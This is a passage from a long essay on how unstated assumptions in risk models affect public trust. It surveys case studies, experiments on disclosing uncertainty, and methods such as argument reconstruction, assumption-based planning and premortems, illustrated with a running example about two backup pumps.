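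De Kwaadsteniet set off this affair by complaining that nobody could tell how wrong the figures might be, not by pointing to a failed forecast or showing that the figures were wrong. He was an insider, so it was difficult to dismiss him as an opponent of environmental policy. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that people object to undisclosed reliance on models even when the results may be right. However, the headlines and debates show only that people paid attention, and trust may have changed much less. Some people may also have distrusted the institute for suspending a critic and cared little about its models.

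### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The British government at first played down the danger. In June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall enough within about three weeks to lift the ban. When it did not, the government extended the ban indefinitely. Some British farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

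The scientists had based their forecast on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it so tightly that plants absorb little. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, in which caesium stays available to roots, so the grass kept taking it up and sheep kept eating it. Farmers heard the three-week forecast but not the assumption about soil behind it.

Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the dispute in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). The farmers objected to how certain the scientists had sounded and how little they seemed to know about hill farming. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce the sheep's uptake of caesium. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment.

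All the rival explanations apply in Cumbria. The forecast failed in public, and the ban cost farmers money. Many farmers had also distrusted the authorities for years because of the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over local farms. Some suspected that Sellafield had caused the new contamination too. Officials attributed it to Chernobyl, but scientists later acknowledged that about half the caesium came from older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

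The case therefore can't show that farmers would have trusted the scientists more if they had known about the soil assumption. It is better evidence that leaving assumptions unstated can do practical harm. If this one had been stated, someone who knew the hills could have pointed out that the soil there isn't clay, and the government might have avoided promising an early end to the ban.

### What people who use models say

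Most users of models never go through a scandal, and their complaints are milder. For *Challenges of using modelling evidence in the visceral leishmaniasis elimination programme*, Dial, Croft and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 researchers and officials concerned with an Indian programme to eliminate visceral leishmaniasis. Sandflies spread this parasitic disease, which kills about 95% of untreated patients. Models of the disease depend heavily on assumptions about who infects the sandflies. A 2011 model suggested that people without symptoms were the main source of infection, but later models pointed to people with visible disease.

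One researcher said that others needed a clear explanation of the methods before they would stop regarding models as "assumption-based speculations". A policy interviewee described outsiders arriving with a finished, mysterious model, which left programme staff wondering how the modellers had got their results without the programme's data. Both described how other people reacted, so their remarks are indirect evidence of distrust.

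The same policy interviewee liked models that showed what would happen under different assumptions, such as people without symptoms causing none of the transmission or 5% of it. Uncertain assumptions did not put this person off when the modeller stated and varied them. The programme also extensively used one model that showed some districts would exceed the elimination target by chance even when transmission was very low.

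Low use of a model doesn't always mean low trust. The interviewees also complained that modellers answered the wrong questions and rarely visited the villages. One said that even when the programme fully believed a result, it felt bound by the World Health Organization's guidelines.

A small American survey asked about assumptions more directly. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) assesses whether new medicines are worth their price, and insurers and government agencies use its reports. Versteeg, Goettsch and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-stakeholder survey on communicating cost-effectiveness uncertainties to stakeholders*, asked readers of ICER's newsletter how clearly ICER explained uncertainty. Sixteen of 18 found the sensitivity analyses clear. These show how the result changes when an input changes. Only 9 of 17 found the communication about the model's assumptions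 clear, and 6 of 17 disagreed that ICER clearly explained how those assumptions affected the results.

ICER states its assumptions, so these readers mostly had trouble working out how the assumptions affected the result. Several asked for the assumptions to be in the executive summary, because some people read nothing else. Even an assumption stated explicitly in a technical chapter may surprise a reader who saw only the summary.

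The survey was completed by 34 people, although the newsletter has more than 8,800 subscribers. None of the 34 worked for a private insurer, and nearly all knew cost-effectiveness analysis well. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably infer that less expert readers would struggle more. However, they asked about clarity, not trust, and readers may trust a report they find unclear.

### When a confident statement turns out wrong

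Experiments can separate factors that were mixed together in the real disputes. In November 2020, before the results of COVID-19 vaccine trials were widely known, researchers asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The others read that it was "between 50 and 70% effective", that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

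The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so admitting uncertainty had not lowered trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had read the confident version. The final difference was d = 0.34, where d is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who read the uncertain version would trust the representative more than a random person who read the confident version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Willingness to have the vaccine also fell more among those who read the confident version.

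This fits the idea that unwarranted certainty damages trust later, but the confident message was also less accurate. It was 20 percentage points off the true figure of 40%, while the lower end of the uncertain message's range was only 10 points off. The uncertain message also gave a reason and made weaker promises. Readers may have been responding to any of these differences.

In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested whether a health authority loses less trust after the same error if it had admitted uncertainty. Their 800 participants read a fictitious statement by the authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The statement mentioned no uncertainty, mentioned some without a reason, or attributed it to either imprecise results or incomplete patient data. All the participants then learned that new data did show a link. The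 authority lost less trust when it had admitted uncertainty, and giving a reason for the uncertainty did not appear to reduce trust.

These two experiments are the closest to the four-step account, but neither reproduces the discovery of a hidden assumption. Participants learned that the facts differed from the statement, but not that the authority had known about a weakness and left it out. In a direct test, researchers would give everyone the same estimate, tell only some of them about a doubtful assumption at the start, and tell everyone about it later. Half of each group would then learn that the estimate had proved right, and the other half that it had proved wrong. If the people who were not told at the start lost more trust even when the estimate was right, concealment alone would be the likely cause.

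### What disclosure costs at the start

Experiments give little support to the worry that candour about uncertainty will immediately put readers off. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly on average. Most of the fall came from verbal statements of uncertainty, such as saying that a number might be higher or lower, and little of it from numerical ranges.

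Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experimental studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust. Twenty-three of the studies found no effect, and the result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. Such flaws were common. For instance, some researchers compared an uncertain message with one that expressed certainty, while others compared it with one that didn't mention uncertainty. Most studies also used invented communicators, so participants knew nothing about their reputation or past conduct. This limits how well the findings apply to a real institute with a history, as in Cumbria.

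The effect of admitting uncertainty seems to depend somewhat on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (d = 0.09) and had no clear effect on attitudes to the subject. Disagreement among experts (d = −0.12) and technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error (d = −0.15), made attitudes slightly less favourable without affecting credibility. All these effects are tiny. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that a random person from the higher-scoring group gives a higher answer than a random person from the other group about 54% of the time.

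An average near zero could also result from larger effects that cancel out. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with 600 Americans. Participants first said how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read that the vaccines either were or weren't linked to a form of facial paralysis, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

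Admitting uncertainty reduced people's trust when the evidence agreed with what they already believed, and increased it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. A second experiment, with 1,001 people and evidence about extreme weather, had the same result. People on both sides of each issue reacted this way, and there was no sign that the uncertainty moved their views further apart.

The result implies that if the pump engineer publishes her doubts about the two pumps, neighbours who already think the plant is safe may trust her less, and those who fear it may trust her more. A survey of the whole town might show no overall change in trust, but she would notice the loss at a public meeting attended mainly by the plant's supporters.

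Scientists can also disclose their value judgements. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed 494 Americans a slide by a fictitious scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about whether bisphenol A, a chemical in many plastics, harms people. Some versions also said that Spence considered either economic growth or public health a top national priority. On a scale from 1 to 7, his ratings fell by 0.75 points when he disclosed that he valued growth and by 0.31 when he disclosed that he valued health.

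The penalty depended on the combination of values and findings. Ratings fell most, by 1.16 points, among people who favoured public health and read that a scientist who valued growth had found no harm. When a scientist who valued growth did find harm, people who favoured growth rated him no lower than a scientist who had disclosed nothing. People may see a conclusion as more honest when it goes against the scientist's values, though several of these subgroups were small.

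Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment with 988 people and a different questionnaire about trustworthiness. Ratings were only 0.12 points lower when Spence disclosed values, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.143). The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.3 points to a very small gain. Spence's conclusion mattered far more, as participants rated Spence almost a full point higher for finding harm than for finding none.

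Hicks and Lobato's sample was about twice as large as the original study's, so their result deserves more weight. But their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and a more conservative audience might react differently. For an analyst who expects to lose trust by being open about values, the more important lesson may be that readers judge her mainly by whether she reports danger.

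These experiments tested the effect of disclosing uncertainty or values, and seldom the effect of disclosing a model's assumptions. Each kind of disclosure gives readers different information. "Between 50 and 70%" gives a range, and "I value public health" gives a possible motive. "We assumed that the two pumps fail independently" gives a claim that a technician can check by looking at the room. Readers might trust an engineer more for letting them check, or less if the technician finds that both pumps stand below the flood line. We can't tell from the average effect of vaccine messages which will happen.

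### Can openness reduce trust that a source deserves?

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that demands for openness had grown in Britain without any evident recovery of trust. She thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency removes secrecy without necessarily preventing deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may write evasively, or release so much unsorted information that nobody can judge it.

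An engineer can satisfy a rule on full disclosure by listing the assumption that the pumps are independent as item 140 of an appendix, where hardly anyone will find it. O'Neill's argument is therefore strong against publishing everything indiscriminately, but weaker against telling readers which few assumptions the result depends on. She wanted people to have information they could check and assess.

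Stephen John argues, more radically, that many people have a false picture of how science works. They may believe, for example, that good scientists never let values or judgement affect their conclusions. When scientists reveal that they do, these people trust them less, although the science is as reliable as before. The neighbours in the calculation at the start of this section could make a similar mistake. They believed that good engineers omit an assumption in only 5% of reports, and if the true figure is 50%, they will distrust many good engineers. In John's argument, the distrust comes from an honest disclosure instead of an omission.

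John's claim is partly an empirical prediction, and Hicks and Lobato tested it. They found no clear evidence that disclosing values makes a scientist seem less trustworthy, which counts against a large effect in the situation they studied. But they tested a mild disclosure, a single slide about an unfamiliar scientist. A full account of how analysts chose hundreds of model inputs might disturb readers more, as Keepin's did.

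Intemann accepts that openness about value judgements is not enough to secure trust, but replies that her opponents haven't shown that hiding the judgements would secure it better. She defines warranted trust as trust for which people have good reasons. She says they need reason to believe that the expert is competent, follows reliable methods, is honest and means well. Openness can provide evidence for each, because it shows where the expert's competence ends, exposes the judgements to correction, avoids misleading anyone, and lets people with other values make up their own minds.

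A simple comparison shows what they would have to show. Suppose that disclosing an assumption costs an amount of trust a, that readers discovering it later costs a larger amount b, and that they discover it with probability q. Concealment then preserves more trust on average only if

q × b < a

or q < a/b. If discovery costs four times as much as disclosure, an analyst who conceals the assumption must expect to be found out less than a quarter of the time. No experiment has measured a and b for the same model assumption, but the vaccine experiments suggest that a can be close to zero. In that case even a small chance of discovery favours disclosure.

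This comparison measures only how much people trust the source, so a concealment that nobody discovers counts as a success. Intemann would not accept that, because people lack good reasons for their trust if it depends on not knowing a figure's weaknesses. John could answer that when the figure is reliable, an uninformed reader who believes it is better off than a partly informed one who rejects it. That is true if the figure is known to be reliable, but readers have difficulty finding out whether it is, and John would be assuming that somebody trustworthy has already done so.

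John's argument also depends on disclosure leaving the work unchanged, which is often false for the assumptions in risk models. Cumbrian farmers knew about their soil, and British farm workers knew how people really sprayed herbicides. If the scientists had stated their assumptions about these subjects, the farmers and workers could have corrected them, making the estimates more trustworthy. John's position is more plausible where outsiders have nothing to contribute, as with a technical choice of statistical method.

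Another objection, which Intemann attributes partly to the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, is that laypeople can't use such disclosures because they can't work out how a value judgement affected a complicated analysis or what the result would have been with a different one. A conflict-of-interest statement, for example, gives readers a reason for suspicion but no way to tell whether the suspicion is justified. Intemann responds that she recommends disclosing only the judgements likely to matter to the audience, just as a doctor needn't tell a patient every detail of an illness.

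Her answer deals with the number of disclosures but only partly with their usefulness. A reader who is told that an assumption matters still doesn't know how much. In the ICER survey, even experienced readers found the effects of assumptions harder to follow than the sensitivity analyses, which suggests that disclosures should show how much changing an assumption would change the result. The engineer could add that the risk would be six times higher if 5% of each pump's failures had a shared cause. A neighbour could then see how much the assumption matters without redoing the calculation.

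People may still reject a model once its assumptions are explained to them. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in testing how models respond to their inputs, and his colleagues cite a case in which stakeholders did so. The rejection could have been a success if the explanation was meant to let people decide whether the model deserved acceptance, rather than to persuade them to accept it.

Neighbours who learn that the engineer treated two pumps in one flood-prone room as independent are right to distrust her figure and reject it. But if they reject a corrected model because it treats the flow of cooling water as constant, when allowing for the real variation would change the risk by only 1%, they lose a useful estimate over an assumption that hardly matters. In that case, the engineer has failed to explain how little the assumption affects the result.

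## Methods for finding unstated assumptions

The pump engineer can explain an assumption to the neighbours only if she knows she has made it. A general warning to look for gaps wouldn't help her much, because people in the fault-tree experiments received one and still gave the missing causes too little weight. She needs a more specific task, such as completing an argument, defending a rival design or explaining an accident that hasn't happened.

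### Completing the argument

Philosophers look for unstated premises by reconstructing an argument. They start with the written conclusion and the author's stated reasons, and ask whether the reasons could all be true and the conclusion false. If so, they add a premise that rules out that case and ask again, until the stated reasons and added premises together imply the conclusion.

The engineer reasons from each pump's failure rate of 1 in 100 to a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both. But the rule for two failures is

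P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

Her records show how often a pump fails in general. The last term is how often the second pump fails when the first has failed, and she has no figure for that. Her argument therefore needs another premise, that the second pump is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. Once somebody writes this premise down, a colleague can ask whether a flood would disable both pumps.

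She must also assume that a pump that starts will keep running for as long as the plant needs it, because she looked up only how often such pumps fail to start.

There is usually more than one way to fill a gap. The engineer could add "if each pump fails on 1 demand in 100, both fail on 1 in 10,000", which makes the argument valid but adds no information. A useful premise is specific enough to check and no stronger than the conclusion requires. Even so, the author may have had a different premise in mind. The philosopher Robert Ennis (1982), in *Identifying Implicit Assumptions*, distinguished the assumptions an argument needs from those its author used. Reconstruction finds the needed ones, so a reviewer who wants to know what the engineer believed has to ask her.

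This method works poorly when the reasoning is inside a computer program, because a report that gives only the program's output leaves the reader hardly any argument to complete. A reader can also reconstruct the premise that the pumps fail independently without seeing any reason to doubt it, since they would have to know about the room to think of the flood.

### Asking what a plan depends on

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the Army's assumptions about its future had become doubtful. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe the method in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners start with an existing plan and the period it covers, then list the plan's assumptions. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change to the plan. It is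 vulnerable if a plausible event within that period could make it fail.

For assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners prepare signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts are events or measurements that would show the assumption starting to fail. Shaping actions are meant to keep it true, and hedging actions are preparations for its failure. If the plant intends to rely on its two pumps for 30 years, their independence is load-bearing, and the river makes it vulnerable. Water standing in the room's drain after heavy rain could be a signpost. Fitting a watertight door would be a shaping action, and keeping a portable pump on higher ground would be a hedging action.

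Planners can find some unstated assumptions by working backwards from what the plan tells people to do. If it has one technician service both pumps on the same visit, somebody must have assumed that the technician won't make the same mistake on both. But planners can't work backwards from an action that isn't in the plan. They may also list an assumption and then drop it because they can't think of a way it could fail.

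Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. As the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes it, a group writes down its current judgement and then every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold. The members challenge each premise by asking how confident they are in it and why, what would undermine it, and whether it was once true but may no longer be. They keep only the premises that are necessary to the judgement.

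The primer's example is the search for a sniper around Washington, DC, in 2002. Investigators and the public assumed the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The killers were a former soldier and a 17-year-old, both black, in a blue car. The example shows what a list of assumptions looks like, but the CIA chose it knowing who the killers were, so it isn't evidence that checking the assumptions would have led investigators to them sooner.

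At the plant, the most useful question might be whether a premise was once true. If the pumps were in separate buildings until a renovation, an older calculation could reasonably have treated them as independent. But the group can challenge only premises that somebody has written down. Pump specialists might list "our failure data are reliable" and spend the whole meeting on it.

There is little evidence that the check improves judgements. In a RAND report on structured techniques in US intelligence, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate whether such techniques worked. In RAND's small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes, but this does not show that their judgements were right more often.

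In the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique related to the key assumptions check, analysts rate each piece of evidence against each possible explanation. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in this technique with colleagues who used no particular method, and found that the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. This doesn't tell us whether the key assumptions check works, but it is a good reason not to assume that it does just because its steps look sensible.

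### Making people disagree

In 1969 the management researcher Richard Mason proposed dialectical inquiry. Planners work out the assumptions behind a company's plan, write down a plausible opposite set, and use it to build a rival plan. Managers then hear a debate over the two plans. Since both plans use the same data, the managers can trace much of the disagreement to assumptions.

Mason and Ian Mitroff developed this into strategic assumption surfacing and testing, described in *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions* (1981). The organisers group people who think alike, so that the groups differ from each other. Each group takes a different strategy and lists the strategy's stakeholders, including anyone whose actions could affect it. For each stakeholder, the group asks what it must assume about them for the strategy to succeed. It then rates the assumptions for importance and certainty,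 and the groups debate the ones they disagree on. In one of the original cases, managers at a drug company disagreed about whether to raise or cut a drug's price, and a central question was whether doctors cared what the drug cost.

For the pumps, one group could defend the present design while another argued for separate buildings. When the groups listed stakeholders, they would include the technician who services both pumps, and they would have to say what they assumed about the technician's work. But a river isn't a stakeholder, so the method could easily miss the flood unless somebody listed the local flood authority. It will also miss any assumption that all the groups share.

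Devil's advocacy takes less work than dialectical inquiry, because the critic attacks the plan without having to build another. The management researcher Richard Cosier argued that devil's advocacy might be enough to get the benefits of analysing assumptions, and that the field evidence for dialectical inquiry was not conclusive. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice, while dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over such advice.

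Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these techniques since Mason's. The case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The experiments mostly used students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers with real plans. That could explain the different results, as could the lack of proper comparisons in the field studies.

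Most of this evidence concerns the quality of decisions, but Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) also had the assumptions rated in a laboratory comparison of groups. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better assumptions and recommendations than ordinary consensus discussion, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. So building a rival plan, as dialectical inquiry requires, may be worth the effort for someone who mainly wants to find assumptions, even if devil's advocacy is as good for reaching a decision. The consensus groups were happier with their work and accepted their decisions more readily, which may be why organisations seldom use either technique.

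Groups can also expose differences in their assumptions by drawing separate diagrams and comparing them. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) describes a workshop on Australian forest fires in which groups separately drew diagrams of what causes fires, with arrows from causes to effects. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate, and each included factors that the other lacked. If one group at the plant drew an arrow from the river to both pumps and another left out the river, comparing the diagrams would reveal the second group's assumption that the river didn't affect the pumps.

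An analyst can search more thoroughly by showing people every pair of factors and asking whether one affects the other. But even ten factors make 45 pairs, and participants find the work tedious.

The results of any of these exercises depend on who takes part. Barons (2025), in *Risk, uncertainty, decision and stakeholders*, notes that analysts use the assumptions normal in their discipline because they learned to work that way. Two groups from the same discipline may therefore share an important assumption even if they disagree about everything else. *Eliciting Model Structures* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. British modellers advised the government that shielding vulnerable people would reduce deaths, but their models left out agency staff who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus between them. Ian Hall, one of the modellers, later said that plenty of people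 could have told the modellers how connected the homes were with the community, if the modellers had asked.

### Going through the system part by part

The methods above start from an argument, a plan or a disagreement. *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions* (Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen, 2020) starts from the system itself. It uses a model from patient safety research that divides a workplace into six components. The table applies these components to the pumps.

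| Component | At the plant | What the engineer may have assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The technician | The technician is rested and knows this type of pump |
| Tasks | Servicing both pumps in one visit | A mistake on one pump won't recur on the other |
| Technology and tools | Two identical pumps with the same lubricant | No defect affects both |
| Physical environment | One room near a river | The room stays dry |
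| Organisation | Another department handles floods | That department has dealt with this room |
| External environment | Weather, budgets, building work upstream | Floods will be no worse than before |

The full procedure, which Langdalen also includes in a doctoral thesis, has these steps:

1. Establish which decision the risk assessment is for. Otherwise nobody can say which facts about the workplace are relevant.
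2. Describe each component, starting with the person, and then consider how the components affect each other, two at a time. Six components make 15 pairs, and an analyst who also considers them three at a time has 20 more combinations, so she keeps only those that matter for the activity.
3. List every "knowledge element", meaning anything uncertain about the real system that the assessment treats as fixed. Record whether each one came from data, models, expert judgement or assumption.
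4. Rate each element as weak, medium or strong for how well supported it is, and as low, medium or high for how much it could change the result and how uncertain that effect is. Then judge which elements are critical.
5. Propose measures for the critical elements, check the measures' costs and side effects, and look through the other elements for possible surprises.

Langdalen and colleagues tried the first four steps on an earlier assessment of a technique for performing tracheotomies at the bedside in intensive care. In a tracheotomy, a doctor makes an opening in the front of a patient's neck for a breathing tube. The earlier team had 12 years of records from a Norwegian hospital and interviews from 30 intensive care units, and grouped what it knew under the doctor, the patient and the system. It considered the doctor's training and the available equipment, but not whether the doctor had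 trained on that equipment. It also implicitly assumed that the doctor would not be tired or stressed.

The new list had 47 elements, 22 of them critical. Most of the value seems to come from the pairs, as with training and equipment. But the framework's designers also ran the trial, and they already had the earlier team's list to improve on. They did not recalculate the risk, so nobody knows whether any of the 22 would have changed it much.

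Their ratings don't fully explain which elements they considered critical. They rated both teamwork and task complexity as well supported, high in impact and low in uncertainty, but listed only teamwork as critical. They deliberately avoided a mechanical scoring rule, which is reasonable, but a reader can't tell why they treated the two differently, so their search for hidden assumptions may have added one.

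Langdalen acknowledges that analysts can also miss assumptions if they leave out combinations. For example, both pumps belong under "technology and tools", so an analyst who pairs only different components may never ask whether vibration from one pump could damage the other. The list also describes the workplace as it is today, and an element that is harmless now may become critical later.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

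In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) describes a method that needs only a plan and the people who know it. After a briefing, the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until they have recorded every reason. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

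In Klein's main example, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing in a long earlier meeting explained that one algorithm would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In Beard's terms, the team had ignored the problem rather than been unaware of it. A premortem makes such problems easier to raise because someone who names a weakness is doing what the leader asked, not criticising a colleague.

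At the plant, the leader would announce that both backup pumps had stopped at once and the plant had lost its cooling. A maintenance worker might then write that the drain had backed up, as it does every spring. Somebody still has to identify the assumption this story challenges, that water will not reach both pumps, and check whether the calculation relies on it. MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018), a worksheet from an American non-profit that does government research, lists uncovering hidden assumptions as one of its purposes. But a team can easily stop once it has a list of things that might go wrong, before identifying the assumptions behind them.

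A premortem is also one-sided. People who are explaining a failure look for reasons why the risk is higher than they thought, so they are unlikely to notice an assumption that exaggerates it. For example, the team could not have discovered that the utility's analysts had been too cautious about the operators by imagining that the new cooling system had failed. They would also have to imagine that it had worked far better than anyone predicted.

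### Do premortems find the assumption that matters?

Klein supports the method with an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He says it showed that people who imagine an event has already happened are 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, a short review of the research, points out that participants gave about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons. An engineer who would have listed ten causes of failure might list 13, but the three extra causes may not include the flood.

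Mitchell and colleagues varied both whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain, and their results suggest that the method produces more reasons because it treats the event as certain. A team that says "this will fail, explain why" would therefore probably do as well as one that pretends to look back.

Other experiments measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a premortem as after listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar result for 53 students who considered a university's response to a security breach.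 A premortem lowered their confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task (d = 0.81). In a second test, with 43 students, groups did not differ clearly from individuals, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Nobody knew whether the flu plan or the university's plan would work, so the results couldn't show whether the less confident students were more accurate. If a plan has a 90% chance of success, a premortem that lowers the team's estimate from 90% to 60% makes that estimate less accurate.

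Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students who listed reasons they might do poorly in a coming exam were no longer overconfident when their predictions were compared with their actual results. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to repeat this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and failed. The exercise is similar enough to a premortem that this failure makes the benefit of premortems less certain, although the students weren't asked to imagine that they had already failed.

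The best evidence for premortems comes from *The premortem* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016), because the researchers used a historical case in which they knew what had gone wrong. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Half of the methods training was in premortems and half in brainstorming, and every team had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and checked which teams had found the serious problems that the original planners had missed.

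The premortem teams found more of those problems and more risks that scored highly on both scales. This is much closer to finding the assumption that matters than listing more reasons is. But 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same case. People also write alone during a premortem, which they normally don't do when brainstorming, so writing alone may have helped as much as imagining the failure.

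Premortems can miss many of a project's risks. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviews 39 premortems from the Savannah River nuclear site in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. In an average of three hours, the teams identified about 32 risks per session, or 1,232 in total. Of the 425 risks that projects later carried on their official lists, 313 (74%) came from premortems. Staff found the other 112 by going through the projects activity by activity.

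EFCOG concludes that premortems are extremely efficient, which seems fair as far as speed goes, but the later reviews found about the same proportion of serious risks. Some 19% of the premortem risks were either high or outside the project's control, and the same share of the 112 risks found later would be about 21 serious risks that the premortems missed. The 74% figure also overstates the premortems' advantage because they came first, so a risk that a later reviewer also thought of would have been credited only to the premortem.

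Even when a team finds the right problem, it may not act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams during a year-long project. On average, the teams came up with 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, but few teams scaled back their designs.

A better test would measure how much the result changes when an assumption changes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) applies this idea to large language models, AI systems that generate text, by testing whether they can name the premises that would most change a forecast. Under one set of instructions, the model lists causes that are both uncertain and influential, with two contradictory premises for each. Under another, it performs a premortem, imagining that the consensus forecast was badly wrong and explaining which assumption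 failed. It does this once for a forecast that was too high and once for a forecast that was too low, which avoids the one-sidedness described above.

Researchers could test human teams in the same way. They would replace each assumption a team lists with its opposite and measure how much the risk figure changes. Reversing "the pumps share no causes of failure" would multiply the engineer's figure by about six, while reversing most of the other items might hardly change it. A team that lists that assumption and two others has therefore done better than a team that lists thirty without it.

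### Why nobody can show that a list is complete

Argument reconstruction can't prove that every assumption has been found, even though a logician can show that a set of premises is enough to imply the conclusion. For the pumps, one of those premises could be that nothing will stop both at once. That covers floods, fires, careless servicing and a lubricant that damages both seals, but it doesn't identify any of them. To check the premise, the engineer has to list the things that could stop both pumps. She then has to assume that her list is complete, which she can't establish by adding more entries.

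An unsuccessful search is still evidence. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her calculation has one important hidden assumption, and that a premortem would find it 70% of the time. If the premortem finds nothing, the chance that the assumption is there falls to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 23%

A second, equally good and independent search would lower the probability to about 8%. But if the same people run the second search with the same blind spots, it stays at 23%. The 70% is also a guess. To measure it, researchers need cases where they already know the hidden assumptions, as in the torpedo study, so they can only test searches on assumptions that somebody has already found.

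Two reviewers could estimate how many assumptions they have both missed by working separately and then comparing their lists. If one finds 20, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, then the second reviewer found half of the first one's assumptions. If she also found half of all the assumptions, the total is about 30. The two lists contain 25 different ones, so about five are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

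The estimate depends on the reviewers searching independently and on every assumption being equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Obvious assumptions will be on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If there are ten more assumptions that nobody with the reviewers' training would notice, the estimate will still be 30 when the true total is 40.

A model can make a correct prediction even when some of its assumptions are wrong. *Eliciting Model Structures* describes an exercise in which thirteen research groups estimated how much radioactive caesium people in Europe had in their bodies after the Chernobyl accident. For 1989, one group's estimates were generally too low because it had wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. Its figures for the most contaminated people were about right, but only because it had also overestimated how much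 contamination varied from person to person. Someone who checked only those figures would have had no reason to look for either error.

The engineer therefore has to stop at some point without proof. Langdalen recommends a quick search when a problem is small and well understood, and a full one when it is large, uncertain or complex. In either case, the engineer can record who took part, what they started from and which parts of the plant they considered. If the record shows that three pump specialists worked from the pump manuals and nobody visited the room, a reader will know where to look next.

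## Deciding which assumptions matter most

After her search, the engineer has more assumptions than she has time to investigate. Kloprogge and colleagues examined a Dutch forecast of deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone, which rested on 24 listed assumptions. If each had only one plausible alternative, there would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, versions to calculate. Testing even one alternative can take a lot of work, because it may require a new model.

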